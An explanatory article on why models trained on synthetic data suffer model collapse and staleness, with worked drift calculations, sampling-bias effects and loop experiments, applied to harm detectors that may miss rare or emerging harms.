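# Why models trained on synthetic data degrade and miss new forms of harm

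## What are the two failures, and why is synthetic data used at all?

Synthetic data are training examples that a model produced. Authentic data, which many papers call "real data", are examples recorded from real people or events, such as posts, photographs, or questions that users typed into a chatbot. Developers of language models now train on large amounts of synthetic data. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Arcee's Trinity models, mostly by rephrasing web text. *It's All Training* (2026) introduced SYNTH, a training corpus made entirely of synthetic data generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

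Training on synthetic data can fail in two ways. Model collapse is a progressive loss of quality or variety when successive models are trained on earlier models' output, though exact definitions differ between papers. Staleness occurs when the world changes after the data is made, so the model's training data doesn't reflect the change.

Both failures matter for harm detectors (also called safety classifiers or guardrails), which label content or requests as harmful or not. Social media platforms run them on posts, and AI companies run them on requests to chatbots. People who mean harm change their methods, so a detector eventually encounters an emerging harm, which is a form of harm, or a new way of expressing one, that appeared or became common after the detector's training data was collected.

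*Exploring responsible applications of Synthetic Data to advance Online Safety Research* (Johansson, Bright and colleagues, 2024) is a report from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It concludes that models trained on synthetic data "risk degradation over time" and so "may not capture new forms of harm", and it says the same of models trained on authentic data. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't distinguish between two mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

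### Tails and generators

A training distribution is the mix of cases in a model's training data, meaning which kinds occur and how often. Its tail consists of the rare cases, which include a lot of harmful content. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would therefore contain about 29 hateful ones, two or three of them violent, and would probably not include any particular threat against any particular group. Coverage is the range of kinds of case that a dataset contains or a detector recognises, and gaps in it appear first in the tail.

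A generative model learns how probable different examples are, p(X), and can produce new ones. A classifier, such as an abuse detector, learns the probability of a label given an example, p(Y | X). This notation comes from Google's *Background*, an introduction to generative models. A generator that has lost a rare kind of abuse stops producing examples of it. A detector trained on that generator's output still returns a label when given such abuse, but it has seen no examples of it in training. The detector produces no data itself, so a feedback loop requires either a generator or a detector that selects the next round's training examples.

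### Separating the two failures

The two failures differ in whether the world changes after data collection and whether training happens once or in a loop. In each round of the loop, called a model generation, developers train a model and use it to generate some of the training data for the next model.

| | Model trained once | Models trained in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| **World stands still** | Neither failure builds up, though one round can already lose some variety | Model collapse can occur. Johansson and colleagues warn that chains of synthetic data move away from their source |
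| **World changes** | Staleness. Johansson and colleagues warn that scaling up old data cannot show later changes | Both failures |

Collapse can happen even when nothing changes in the outside world. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), which gave the effect its name, describes models that forget the true distribution "even in the absence of a shift in the distribution over time". In early collapse, a model loses information about the tail. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance. The main cause is that each round works from a finite sample, which can miss rare cases. The Turing warning about chains is also about collapse. Johansson and colleagues wrote that when synthetic data train a model that generates more synthetic data, the chain can grow more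 and more distant from the original dataset. They advised recording where each batch came from and what it was used to produce.

Staleness can occur after one round of training, without a loop. It results from distribution shift, a change in the world that makes current cases differ from the training data. Suppose a developer has 1,000 abusive messages from 2021 and has a model write a thousand variants of each. None of the resulting million messages contains a slur coined in 2023. This is why Johansson and colleagues caution that scaling up a dataset does not address shifts that came after its collection. They also count "as yet unseen or hypothetical scenarios" among the things that synthetic data can supply, and a generator with newer training data may produce examples of newer harms. But in those cases the new information comes from the newer generator, or from whoever thought up the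 scenario, and not from the extra volume.

Both failures occur when models are repeatedly trained on synthetic data while the world changes, and both affect the tail of the distribution, where rare cases are. New forms of harm are rare at first, so they are among the cases that model collapse removes first.

The results also depend on how developers combine data across model generations. Under replacement, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data. Under accumulation, developers add the new synthetic data to all earlier data, including the original authentic data. Accumulation keeps the tail of the old data in the training set, but it cannot supply examples of a harm that the old data never contained. To cover new harms, developers can add fresh authentic data, meaning authentic examples collected for the current model generation.

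Some signs of degradation can appear even in the table's mildest case, where a model is trained for one round and the world doesn't change. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 language models, each trained in a single round. Rephrased web text caused no degradation at foreseeable scales, but mixtures that included generated textbooks showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. The kind of synthetic data therefore matters even in a single round, and knowing only that a model was trained on synthetic data is not enough to predict much.

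### Why developers use synthetic data anyway

The most obvious reason to use synthetic data is that real examples are scarce. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues measured, finding 1,000 violent hateful tweets by random sampling would require labelling about 4 million tweets, or 12 million judgements with three annotators per tweet, as in their study. Developers can search by keyword instead, but that mostly finds abuse they already knew about. Platforms also restrict outside researchers' use of their data. Tonneau and colleagues chose tweets from 2022 because large-scale public access to Twitter still existed then.

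A generator can supply the missing examples. *GRAID* (Kazemi Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) addresses this shortage for harmful text, and its generated examples improved detectors on two benchmark datasets. Johansson and colleagues' review includes a project that generated a million examples of hate speech, hundreds of thousands more than were available before. The detectors improved mainly because they caught more hate speech.

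Criminal law restricts access to some material. *Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), which came out of a project to detect child sexual abuse images, identifies access to data as the most significant difficulty, because only authorised agencies may hold such images. Developers cannot avoid this restriction by using synthetic data, because UK law already covers AI-generated images, according to the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet. The Act also makes it an offence to possess or supply image generators optimised to make child sexual abuse images, though ministers can permit particular organisations to hold such generators for purposes like testing.

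Privacy is another reason to use synthetic data. Real abusive messages have senders and victims, so a dataset of invented messages should be easier to share. But Johansson and colleagues warn that generators can reproduce fragments of the real data they learned from, so synthetic data are not private by default. Algorithms that hide individuals also tend to pull outliers towards the average, so low-probability events can go missing before any loop begins.

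Finally, someone has to read the harmful content. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company and found moderate-to-severe psychological distress in 24.4% of them. Moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. This pattern is consistent with exposure causing distress, but a one-off survey can't establish that it did. Synthetic data spares people some of this work, but red-teamers, who deliberately provoke models into harmful output, must still read and document that output. *When Testing AI Tests Us* treats their work as a similar risk to mental health.

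### How developers build a dataset for a harm detector

The pipelines differ in detail, but most run from a list of harms to a filtered set of labelled examples. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) gives the counts for one, which produced data on cybersecurity and chemical harm:

1. **Harm list.** A written policy sets out what to block (requests that aim to attack, deceive or harm) and what to allow (defensive, educational or authorised security work).
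2. **Seeds.** A language model turns the policy into personas and 200 scenarios, half to block and half to allow.
3. **Generation.** The model writes 15 dialogues for each combination of persona, scenario and category. Ten personas make a ceiling of 60,000 dialogues; 53,333 came out.
4. **Labels.** A model grades each dialogue, and the researchers compare the grade with the category they had asked for.
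5. **Filtering.** The researchers drop dialogues on the basis of those grades. They kept 46,623, so about one in eight went.

A "helpful-only" model, one that does not refuse such requests, did the writing and the grading. An ordinary chatbot refuses some of this work. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes generated abuse data that reflect the generator's safety constraints, including a tendency to avoid writing certain categories of harm.

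The harm list can be short or very long. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a detector trained entirely on synthetic data, with a list of 16 categories that its builders took from earlier work. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories to produce about 1.26 million records. For each harmful subcategory, HaloGuard's pipeline also writes a harmless version that keeps the topic and alarming vocabulary but changes the intent, so that the detector cannot succeed by spotting keywords. The cybersecurity and chemical pipeline instead told its generator to avoid grey areas. Its filter probably removed more of the borderline cases, since a grader and a generator would disagree most often on those.

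Labeling also introduces errors, because mistaken labels go into the training set as if they were correct. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) built a detector for the gaming platform Roblox and used language models to judge their generated examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o, their reference for label quality, caught about 90% of the violations human experts had marked and wrongly flagged about 9% of the acceptable cases.

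Generated text also tends to be clean and uniform in style, as HaloGuard points out, and a detector can perform better on it than on real traffic. To address this, HaloGuard imitates the style of real corpora.

Coverage depends heavily on the seeds. *It's All Training* tested a SYNTH model on people and things outside its seed articles, and the model declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. Declining is good behaviour in that setting, but a detector with only two labels cannot decline. Every ingredient of the detector's data, from the harm list to the generator's own training, also has a cutoff date and covers nothing after it.

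### The measures

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. *N-Grams and Language Models* (Singh, 2023) defines it as the Nth root of the inverse probability of a test text of N words. For example, if a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the inverse is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. A model that gave each word a probability of 1/4 would have the same perplexity. When Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model further on Wikipedia text, its perplexity on that kind of text fell from 115 to 34. A renewed rise in perplexity on authentic text over later model generations is a sign of collapse, although an average over mostly ordinary text can hide losses in the tail.

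Detectors need other measures. Recall is the share of harmful cases that a detector catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful. F1 combines them into a score from 0 to 1 by dividing twice their product by their sum.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a detector flags 150 messages, 60 of them correctly. Its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, its precision is 60/150, or 0.40, and its F1 is 0.48. Its accuracy, the share of all messages it labels correctly, is 98.7%. A detector that never flags anything would have a higher accuracy, 99%, which is why Google advises against using accuracy when one class is rare.

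Suppose a new slur comes into use and adds 25 harmful messages, all of which the detector misses. Recall falls to 60/125, or 0.48, but precision does not change because the detector flags exactly the same messages as before. If the test messages date from the same period as the training data, they include none of the 25, and measured recall stays at 0.60. Only a time-split test, which uses messages from after the training data was collected, would show the drop.

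## How do errors compound when each model learns from the last one's output?

The simplest way to study model collapse is to assume the real world doesn't change and follow one dataset through repeated rounds of training and generation. In each round, the model's output replaces the data it was trained on, with the dataset staying the same size and no outside data added.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute the damage to three kinds of error. The main one, which they call statistical approximation error, comes from finite sampling. It shrinks as the sample grows and would disappear with infinitely many records.

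Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution. One example is a single bell curve fitted to data that come from two. If the two clusters sit at −3 and +3, the best single curve peaks at 0, where there are almost no data, so the model will generate many examples of a kind that barely exists. More data would not help. On its own, though, this error occurs only once, because the second model learns from data that do follow a single bell curve, which it can represent exactly.

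Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the optimiser's biases or a slightly wrong objective. It would remain even with infinite data and a model that could represent any distribution. The three types of error also interact. A more flexible model can follow the true distribution more closely, but it can also fit the noise in a finite sample, and the next model then learns that noise as if it were part of the true distribution.

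Finite sampling is enough to cause collapse without any help from the other two, and its effect is easy to calculate.

### A rare harm in 10,000 records

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, five of which show one particular harm, such as a scam aimed at recently bereaved people. Suppose also that every model fits its data perfectly, giving each kind of record a probability equal to its share of the data. A model trained on this dataset then gives the harm probability q = 5/10,000 = 0.0005.

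The next dataset consists of M = 10,000 independent draws. If each draw contains the harm with probability q = 0.0005, the probability that none of them does is (1 − q)^M = 0.9995^10,000, or about 0.7%. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) gives the same formula for a word dropping out of a body of text.

Even a 0.7% risk matters because the loss is permanent. A perfectly fitted model gives probability zero to anything absent from its data, so once the scam disappears from the data, no later model can write an example of it unless someone adds outside data. The risk also changes from round to round. If the number of examples falls from five to three, the chance of losing the scam in the next round rises to about 5%.

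To find the chance of loss after several rounds, it helps to follow a single record. Each of the 10,000 new draws copies that record with probability 1/10,000, so it leaves one copy on average, and the number of copies very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 (the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events). Let x be the probability that a record's line has died out after k rounds. The line is extinct after k + 1 rounds if the line of every direct copy has died out k rounds later. Averaging over the possible numbers of copies, j, gives:

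new x = Σ (e^(−1) / j!) · x^j = e^(x − 1)

Starting from x = 0 and applying this rule repeatedly gives 0.368, 0.531, 0.626, 0.688 and, after five rounds, 0.732. After ten rounds x is 0.842. The scam disappears only when all five original lines have died out. Those lines are almost independent, so the chance is x to the fifth power: 0.732^5 = 0.21 after five rounds and 0.842^5 = 0.42 after ten. The same rule covers other starting counts:

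| Rounds | Harm gone, if it began with 1 case | With 5 cases | With 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 73% | 21% | almost 0 |
| 10 | 84% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 96% | 83% | 15% |

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derive an equivalent recursion and show that a symbol with λ copies in the original data survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). The time it takes to forget a symbol therefore grows roughly in proportion to how often it first appeared. A scam with five cases in the original data is more likely than not to be gone after 13 rounds, while one with 50 cases reaches that point after about 140.

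This process has no bias against rare cases. Riis proves that, in this kind of resampling, the expected number of cases after each round equals the number before it. Across many separate chains of models, the average after ten rounds is therefore still five cases, but 42% of the chains have none and the rest average about 8.7. If the loop runs for long enough, every chain ends with a single kind of record. Shumailov and colleagues show that the probability of each kind being the one left equals its original share, so the scam, which started as 0.05% of the records, has a 99.95% chance of vanishing.

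Biologists call this process genetic drift. Gene variants become more or less common by chance because each generation of a finite population is a random sample of the one before. Riis shows that when the whole corpus is replaced and words are drawn independently, the process exactly matches the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) compares the process to rare surnames vanishing from small villages although nothing selects against them.

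Population genetics has a standard measure of diversity, which applied here is the probability that two randomly chosen records are of different kinds. Under drift, it is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, where n is the number of records. For n = 10,000, it falls by 0.1% over ten rounds, while a harm that starts with five cases has a 42% chance of disappearing. An overall measure of diversity can therefore barely change while rare kinds of record are lost.

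A developer who checked only the share of harmful records would also miss the disappearance of particular harms. Suppose 5% of the dataset was harmful, with 100 different harms and five cases of each. After ten rounds, about 42 of the harms would be gone, but the others would have become more common, so the total number of harmful records would still be around 500, give or take 70 or so.

### How closely real models follow the arithmetic

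Real models do not fit their training data perfectly, and the errors can slow collapse or speed it up. Gilestro ran trained networks through the loop and compared them with exact drift. Networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than exact drift predicts, but they also preserved false variants. An image model concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster.

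*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a similar comparison on text, using *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*. A simple model that predicts each word from the previous two lost rare words through sampling, much as expected from drift. OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, lost more rare words than expected from drift at the first copy and fewer in later copies.

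A lost harm can return if the model assigns some probability to items it has never seen. A language model, for example, might write the bereavement scam again by chance. But nothing in its training data would distinguish that scam from countless other unseen items, most of which do not exist, so the information that the scam is real is still lost.

Longer patterns are also lost more easily than single words. When Riis's model has no record of a particular context, it falls back on a shorter one. The text stays fluent, but a more generic phrase replaces the distinctive one. A coded threat built from ordinary words could disappear this way even if every word in it remained common.

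### The narrowing bell curve

Some features of a record are quantities rather than categories. Suppose each message has a score for how explicit its threats are, and the scores follow a bell curve (Gaussian distribution). Each model estimates the curve's mean and variance from n scores, then generates n new scores for the next model to learn from.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that, with n fixed, the variance tends to zero with probability 1, so eventually every message has practically the same score. This happens even with the unbiased estimate of variance, which is right on average in every round.

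The reason is that the errors multiply. Suresh and colleagues write the step as:

new variance = old variance × χ²(n−1) / (n−1)

Here χ²(n−1) is a random number from the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is n − 1, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. With n = 100, though, the multiplier is typically about 14% above or below 1. A rise of 14% followed by a fall of 14% gives 1.14 × 0.86 = 0.98, so the variance ends up 2% lower even though the two errors average to zero. More precisely, the logarithm of the multiplier averages about −1/(n−1), so the typical variance is multiplied by about e^(−1/(n−1)) each round.

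The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so its logarithm falls half as fast, and it halves after about 2(n−1) × ln 2 rounds, or 137 rounds for n = 100. A message at least three standard deviations above the mean initially has about a 1 in 740 chance of appearing. Once the standard deviation has halved, the same cutoff is six standard deviations above the mean, and the chance falls to about 1 in a billion if the mean stays the same. But the mean also drifts, because each estimate of it is slightly off and later rounds don't correct the error. Over those 137 rounds, it typically moves by almost one original standard deviation.

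As with the scam, the average over many chains is misleading. Nearly all chains narrow, but the mean variance stays constant because a few develop enormous variances. Those few also drift extremely far from the original distribution, which is why the expected distance from it grows without limit in the same theorem.

Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow when models fit their data almost ideally. With 10,000 records per round, the standard deviation would take nearly 14,000 rounds to halve. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that collapse in this setting is almost certain unless the amount of data grows fast enough or earlier data stay in the training set, which a later section covers. But no developer will run 14,000 rounds, so on this evidence drift threatens rare cases but not the bulk of a large dataset.

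Actual loops can fail much sooner than the bell-curve formula predicts. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, repeatedly fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures. Quality began to decline in the third round, and within two or three more rounds the pictures could be unrecognisable. For one of the datasets, which held about 1,000 photographs of faces, the formula gives a halving time of nearly 1,400 rounds. The bell curve is a crude model of an image generator, but a gap that large suggests that something other than drift contributed to the decline.

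### Errors that all push the same way

Drift is as likely to raise a rare harm's share of the data as to lower it, and larger samples make these swings smaller. Larger samples do little to slow a systematic bias, which moves every chain of models in the same direction each round.

Even a tiny bias compounds over many rounds. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of variance divides by n instead of n − 1, which makes it about 1% too low when n = 100. This bias shrinks the variance as fast as drift does, so together they halve the standard deviation in about 69 rounds, instead of the 137 it would take with drift alone. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) reports that such biased estimates worsen the loss of diversity. Unlike this bias, those that developers introduce when they generate, filter and label data don't fade as n grows.

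Most generators do not sample from the distribution they learned, because developers adjust them to favour likely outputs, which tend to look better. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) models this by multiplying the variance by a number λ, at most 1, before each draw. With λ = 0.9, the standard deviation halves in 12 rounds if each round has 100 records, and in 13 if each has a million. With a million records, drift alone would take about 1.4 million rounds to halve it. In the paper's experiments with image models, this kind of sampling kept individual pictures realistic but made variety disappear faster.

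Language models have several settings with the same effect. Temperature is the best known: the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so any T below 1 makes likely words likelier. Apply T = 0.9 to the choice between the bereavement scam and everything else, and the expected number of cases in 10,000 falls from 5 to 2.2 after one round, 0.8 after two and 0.3 after three. Under drift it would have stayed at 5. (Real models apply temperature word by word, so the effect on a whole message varies.)

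Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a threshold, usually between 0.9 and 0.95, and discards the rest (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of words. Beam search tracks several candidate texts and returns the most probable one it finds. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that low temperatures and tight cut-offs remove tail events from the generated text, which then becomes the next model's training set.

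In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) tested these settings in otherwise identical loops. They fine-tuned two small language models on Wikipedia text, had them continue human-written passages, and then fine-tuned the original pretrained models on the continuations, for nine rounds. The table gives perplexity on authentic text and a diversity score, which falls as text becomes more repetitive and is 89 for human text.

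| How the model chose words | GPT-2 perplexity, first → last | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29 → 78 | 17 → 11 | 13 → 89 | 7 → 3 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29 → 45 | 88 → 25 | 13 → 24 | 83 → 24 |
| Top-k, 50 words | 29 → 48 | 85 → 70 | 13 → 19 | 83 → 57 |
| Top-p, 0.95 | 29 → 49 | 92 → 87 | 13 → 22 | 87 → 47 |
| No adjustment | 29 → 59 | 95 → 100 | 13 → 15 | 91 → 92 |

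The results for SmolLM2, the newer model, fit the theory well. Unadjusted sampling did almost no damage in nine rounds, and every method that favoured likely words did more damage. Both models lost about 70% of their diversity at a temperature of 0.9, which sounds like a mild setting.

Without any sampling adjustments, GPT-2's text stayed varied, but its score for similarity to human writing fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. This is probably because GPT-2's learned distribution contains a lot of low-probability nonsense, which unadjusted sampling passes on along with the genuine rare cases. Developers adjust sampling largely to avoid this problem. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) describes how seeking the most likely text produces repetitive and generic writing, while sampling without a cut-off risks drawing from the part of the distribution where the model is least reliable.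 Turning the adjustments off therefore helps only if the model's low-probability outputs are good enough to be worth sampling.

The beam-search row also applies to the original work on collapse. Shumailov and colleagues generated their language-model data with a five-way beam search, which added a strong bias towards likely text to the effects of drift. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search. Loops built on current systems should therefore lose variety more slowly than that experiment implies, at least from that bias.

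Image generators have a counterpart to temperature called guidance, which controls how strictly a picture follows its prompt. Yoon and colleagues varied guidance and 11 other factors, and guidance had the largest effect on the speed of collapse. A setting of 7.5, a common choice for attractive pictures, led to garish colours and repeated patterns, while 1.0 led to blur. On their cartoon dataset, the pictures declined most slowly at 2.5. So the bias can run in more than one direction, and finding the least damaging setting takes trial and error.

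Developers usually filter out some of what a generator writes. This is sensible for a single round, but a filter that keeps the most typical examples trims the tail every time. If it dropped one example in eight, the proportion discarded in the cybersecurity and chemical pipeline described earlier, and always dropped those furthest from the average, it would remove 43% of a bell curve's variance in one round and halve the standard deviation in fewer than three. The real pipeline filtered on disagreements over labels, not distance from the average, so its losses could be much smaller.

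Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analyse the general case, in which a developer keeps the generated examples closest to some target. Their motivating example is institutions such as hospitals, which can check synthetic records only against their own partial data. They prove that the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, even under accumulation, which keeps the variance from vanishing when there is no such filter. A company that judges generated abuse by its resemblance to abuse it has already seen is in a similar position, since its filter will tend to reject new kinds.

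In Riis's model, deeper structure is lost over time when published text merely reflects existing patterns, but it can be preserved when published text has passed a test of quality, correctness or novelty. A filter that rewarded unusual but valid examples of harm would shift the training data towards rare cases, though someone would have to be able to tell which unusual examples were valid.

A training loop can be biased even when all the content is authentic, if the previous model supplies the labels. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of health workers who could be doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses. A classifier that always picks the more likely label marks them all as nurses, and those labels go into the next training set. Labeling a random two-thirds of the photographs "nurse" and the rest "doctor" would preserve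 the proportions. Harm detectors normally pick the more likely label. If a third of the messages of some ambiguous kind are harmful, such a detector marks them all harmless, and the next model learns that the whole category is safe.

How much errors compound depends on how far the first model's labels are from the true proportions. Taori and Hashimoto analyse the case where each round adds m labels from people and k from the model. They prove that if the error does not grow as the dataset does, the total distortion stays below the initial error times (m + k)/m. When the model supplies 80% of new labels, the multiplier is 5. In one experiment, half the pictures were of dogs and the classifier's initial error was small. After 90 rounds, its share of "dog" labels had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In another, the pictures showed activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled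 female. The first model labelled 90% of them female, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. For activities with mostly male labels, the model drifted towards "male" instead.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of classifiers, each learning from its predecessor's labels. These labels alone were enough to make minority groups fare worse over time. In other experiments, a chain of generators supplied the pictures and a chain of classifiers supplied the labels. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the two feedback effects together reduced accuracy by 15% and erased the minority group from the data.

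## What happened in experiments that repeated the training loop?

The best-known test of these predictions used OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations formed a dataset the same size as the original, and the next model trained on it. They ran the loop for nine model generations and repeated it five times with different random seeds.

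Training on the authentic articles lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on synthetic text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62. The later models were clearly worse than one trained on the authentic articles, but still much better than one with no Wikipedia training.

In another version, Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original data in every round and found only minor degradation. But they also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason the degradation was minor.

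The generated text changed in two ways. A growing share of it was text to which the first model, trained on authentic articles, would have assigned a high probability. Drift and beam search would both be expected to cause this narrowing. But later models also produced text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. To test whether such repetition was causing the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues reran the loop with a penalty for repeating words. The models then picked less likely continuations, perplexity doubled, and the collapse was at least as bad.

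This experiment is a poor guide to how fast other loops will fail, for reasons beyond beam search. OPT-125M is tiny by current standards, and Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model each time because training from scratch would have cost too much. Every generation also wrote its continuations from blocks of original Wikipedia text, so even the fully synthetic loop kept receiving authentic prompts, which probably made the collapse milder.

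A larger model also degraded. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is 64 times the size of OPT-125M, on its own version of the same Wikipedia text. The model's test perplexity rose in every round from the first to the fifth, even with high-temperature sampling, which should preserve more variety.

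### Narrowing before the scores get worse

Perplexity rose early in those loops, so testing the models on authentic text would have revealed the damage. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) looked for damage that begins while perplexity still seems fine. The main measure was entropy, which describes how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. An entropy of 3.48 corresponds to choosing among about 32 equally likely words, and 0.78 to about two (assuming natural logarithms).

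Zhang ran GPT-2, a model about the size of OPT-125M, through ten rounds on the same Wikipedia dataset. One loop had no safeguards and another mixed in 10% authentic data:

| Generation | Entropy, no safeguards | Perplexity, no safeguards | Entropy, 10% authentic | Perplexity, 10% authentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
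| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 | 1.87 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 156.4 | 2.05 | 30.8 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

Without safeguards, perplexity improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over two generations, while the effective number of words the model chose among fell from 32 to 14. In the third generation that number was about eight, and perplexity was still better than at the start. Perplexity then doubled in a single generation and reached 208 by generation 10.

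Zhang's main experiment used a smaller model and TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Zhang dated hidden damage to the first generation in which entropy fell below half its starting value, and visible failure to the first in which perplexity exceeded five times its lowest value so far and never recovered. Where entropy was ambiguous, Zhang also measured how much the model's internal representations changed between generations. Across five runs, the median was generation 4 for hidden damage and generation 6 for visible failure.

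The two-generation warning is less reliable than it sounds. Zhang reports that hidden damage came first in all five runs, but the interquartile ranges (4 to 6 for hidden damage, 6 to 6 for visible failure) imply that there was no warning in at least one run. The planned share of synthetic data also rose in steps and first reached 100% at generation 4, so the timing partly reflects the schedule. If the GPT-2 loop followed the same schedule, the larger share of authentic text in the early rounds would help explain why its perplexity improved at first.

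Which measure warns first also depends on the thresholds chosen. In the GPT-2 loop without safeguards, entropy fell below half its starting value at generation 4, three generations before perplexity passed five times its lowest value. But perplexity had already more than doubled by generation 4, and anyone monitoring it would have reacted before it rose fivefold. The useful warning was the steady fall in entropy over the first three generations. In the loop with 10% authentic data, entropy dropped below half by generation 2 and then recovered, so an alarm set at that level would have gone off even though the loop never collapsed.

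Zhang also tried to repair models from one of the TinyStories runs and found that later generations were harder to fix. A short round of training with 0.5% original data brought the generation 2 and 4 models to perplexities of 64 and 57, but left those from generations 6 and 8 at 92 and 124. Training four times as long with 10% original data repaired all four, bringing their perplexities to between 37 and 41.

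Zhang built a regulator that cuts the share of synthetic data when entropy falls. It prevented collapse in all five TinyStories runs, with a final perplexity of 11.9, while the unregulated loops ended in the millions on average. But a constant synthetic share of 27%, equal to the regulator's average, did slightly better, at 10.9. Even randomly shuffling the regulator's settings gave 11.6. Zhang points out that a developer wouldn't know in advance that 27% would work well, and argues that a regulator would be more useful when conditions change. That is plausible, but the experiment kept conditions fixed. In this setting, the protection probably came from using less synthetic data, and adjusting the amount in response to entropy probably added little.

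### A steady count of a changing category

Entropy describes a model's predictions as a whole, so you can't tell from it which content is disappearing. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) followed one category through the loop. They used only the T-shirts and bags from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing and accessories. Bags were the rare category, making up 20% of the mixture, and T-shirts made up the other 80%.

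A fixed classifier sorted the generated pictures. The "rare region" was every picture it labelled as a bag. The "core" was the subset of typical bags, those with a bag score at or above the median for authentic bags. The core therefore held about half of all authentic bags, or 10% of the whole mixture.

In each round, the generator trained from scratch on only 128 pictures, 72 new real ones and 56 made by the previous generator. In some runs, Zhang and colleagues also altered the synthetic pictures before feeding them back. The generator makes each picture from a short list of numbers, and they added random noise to those numbers, which changed the picture somewhat.

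After six rounds with this noise, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags. But typical bags had fallen from about 10% of all pictures to under 6%, which is 57% of their original share. Without the noise, they fell to 82% of their original share.

The count of bags stayed up even as typical bags became rarer, because the noise pushed some T-shirts over the boundary, where the classifier labelled them as bags. It also pushed typical bags towards the edge of the category. On average, the noise raised the share of fed-back pictures labelled as bags from 21.8% to 24.0%, while the share that were typical bags fell from 6.5% to 2.8%.

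The missing pictures were the most typical members of a minority category, whereas drift theory mainly concerns the loss of the oddest ones. The count of abusive messages can stay steady while particular harms disappear, as the earlier example showed. It could also stay steady during a loss like this one, with mislabelled or borderline messages replacing clear examples.

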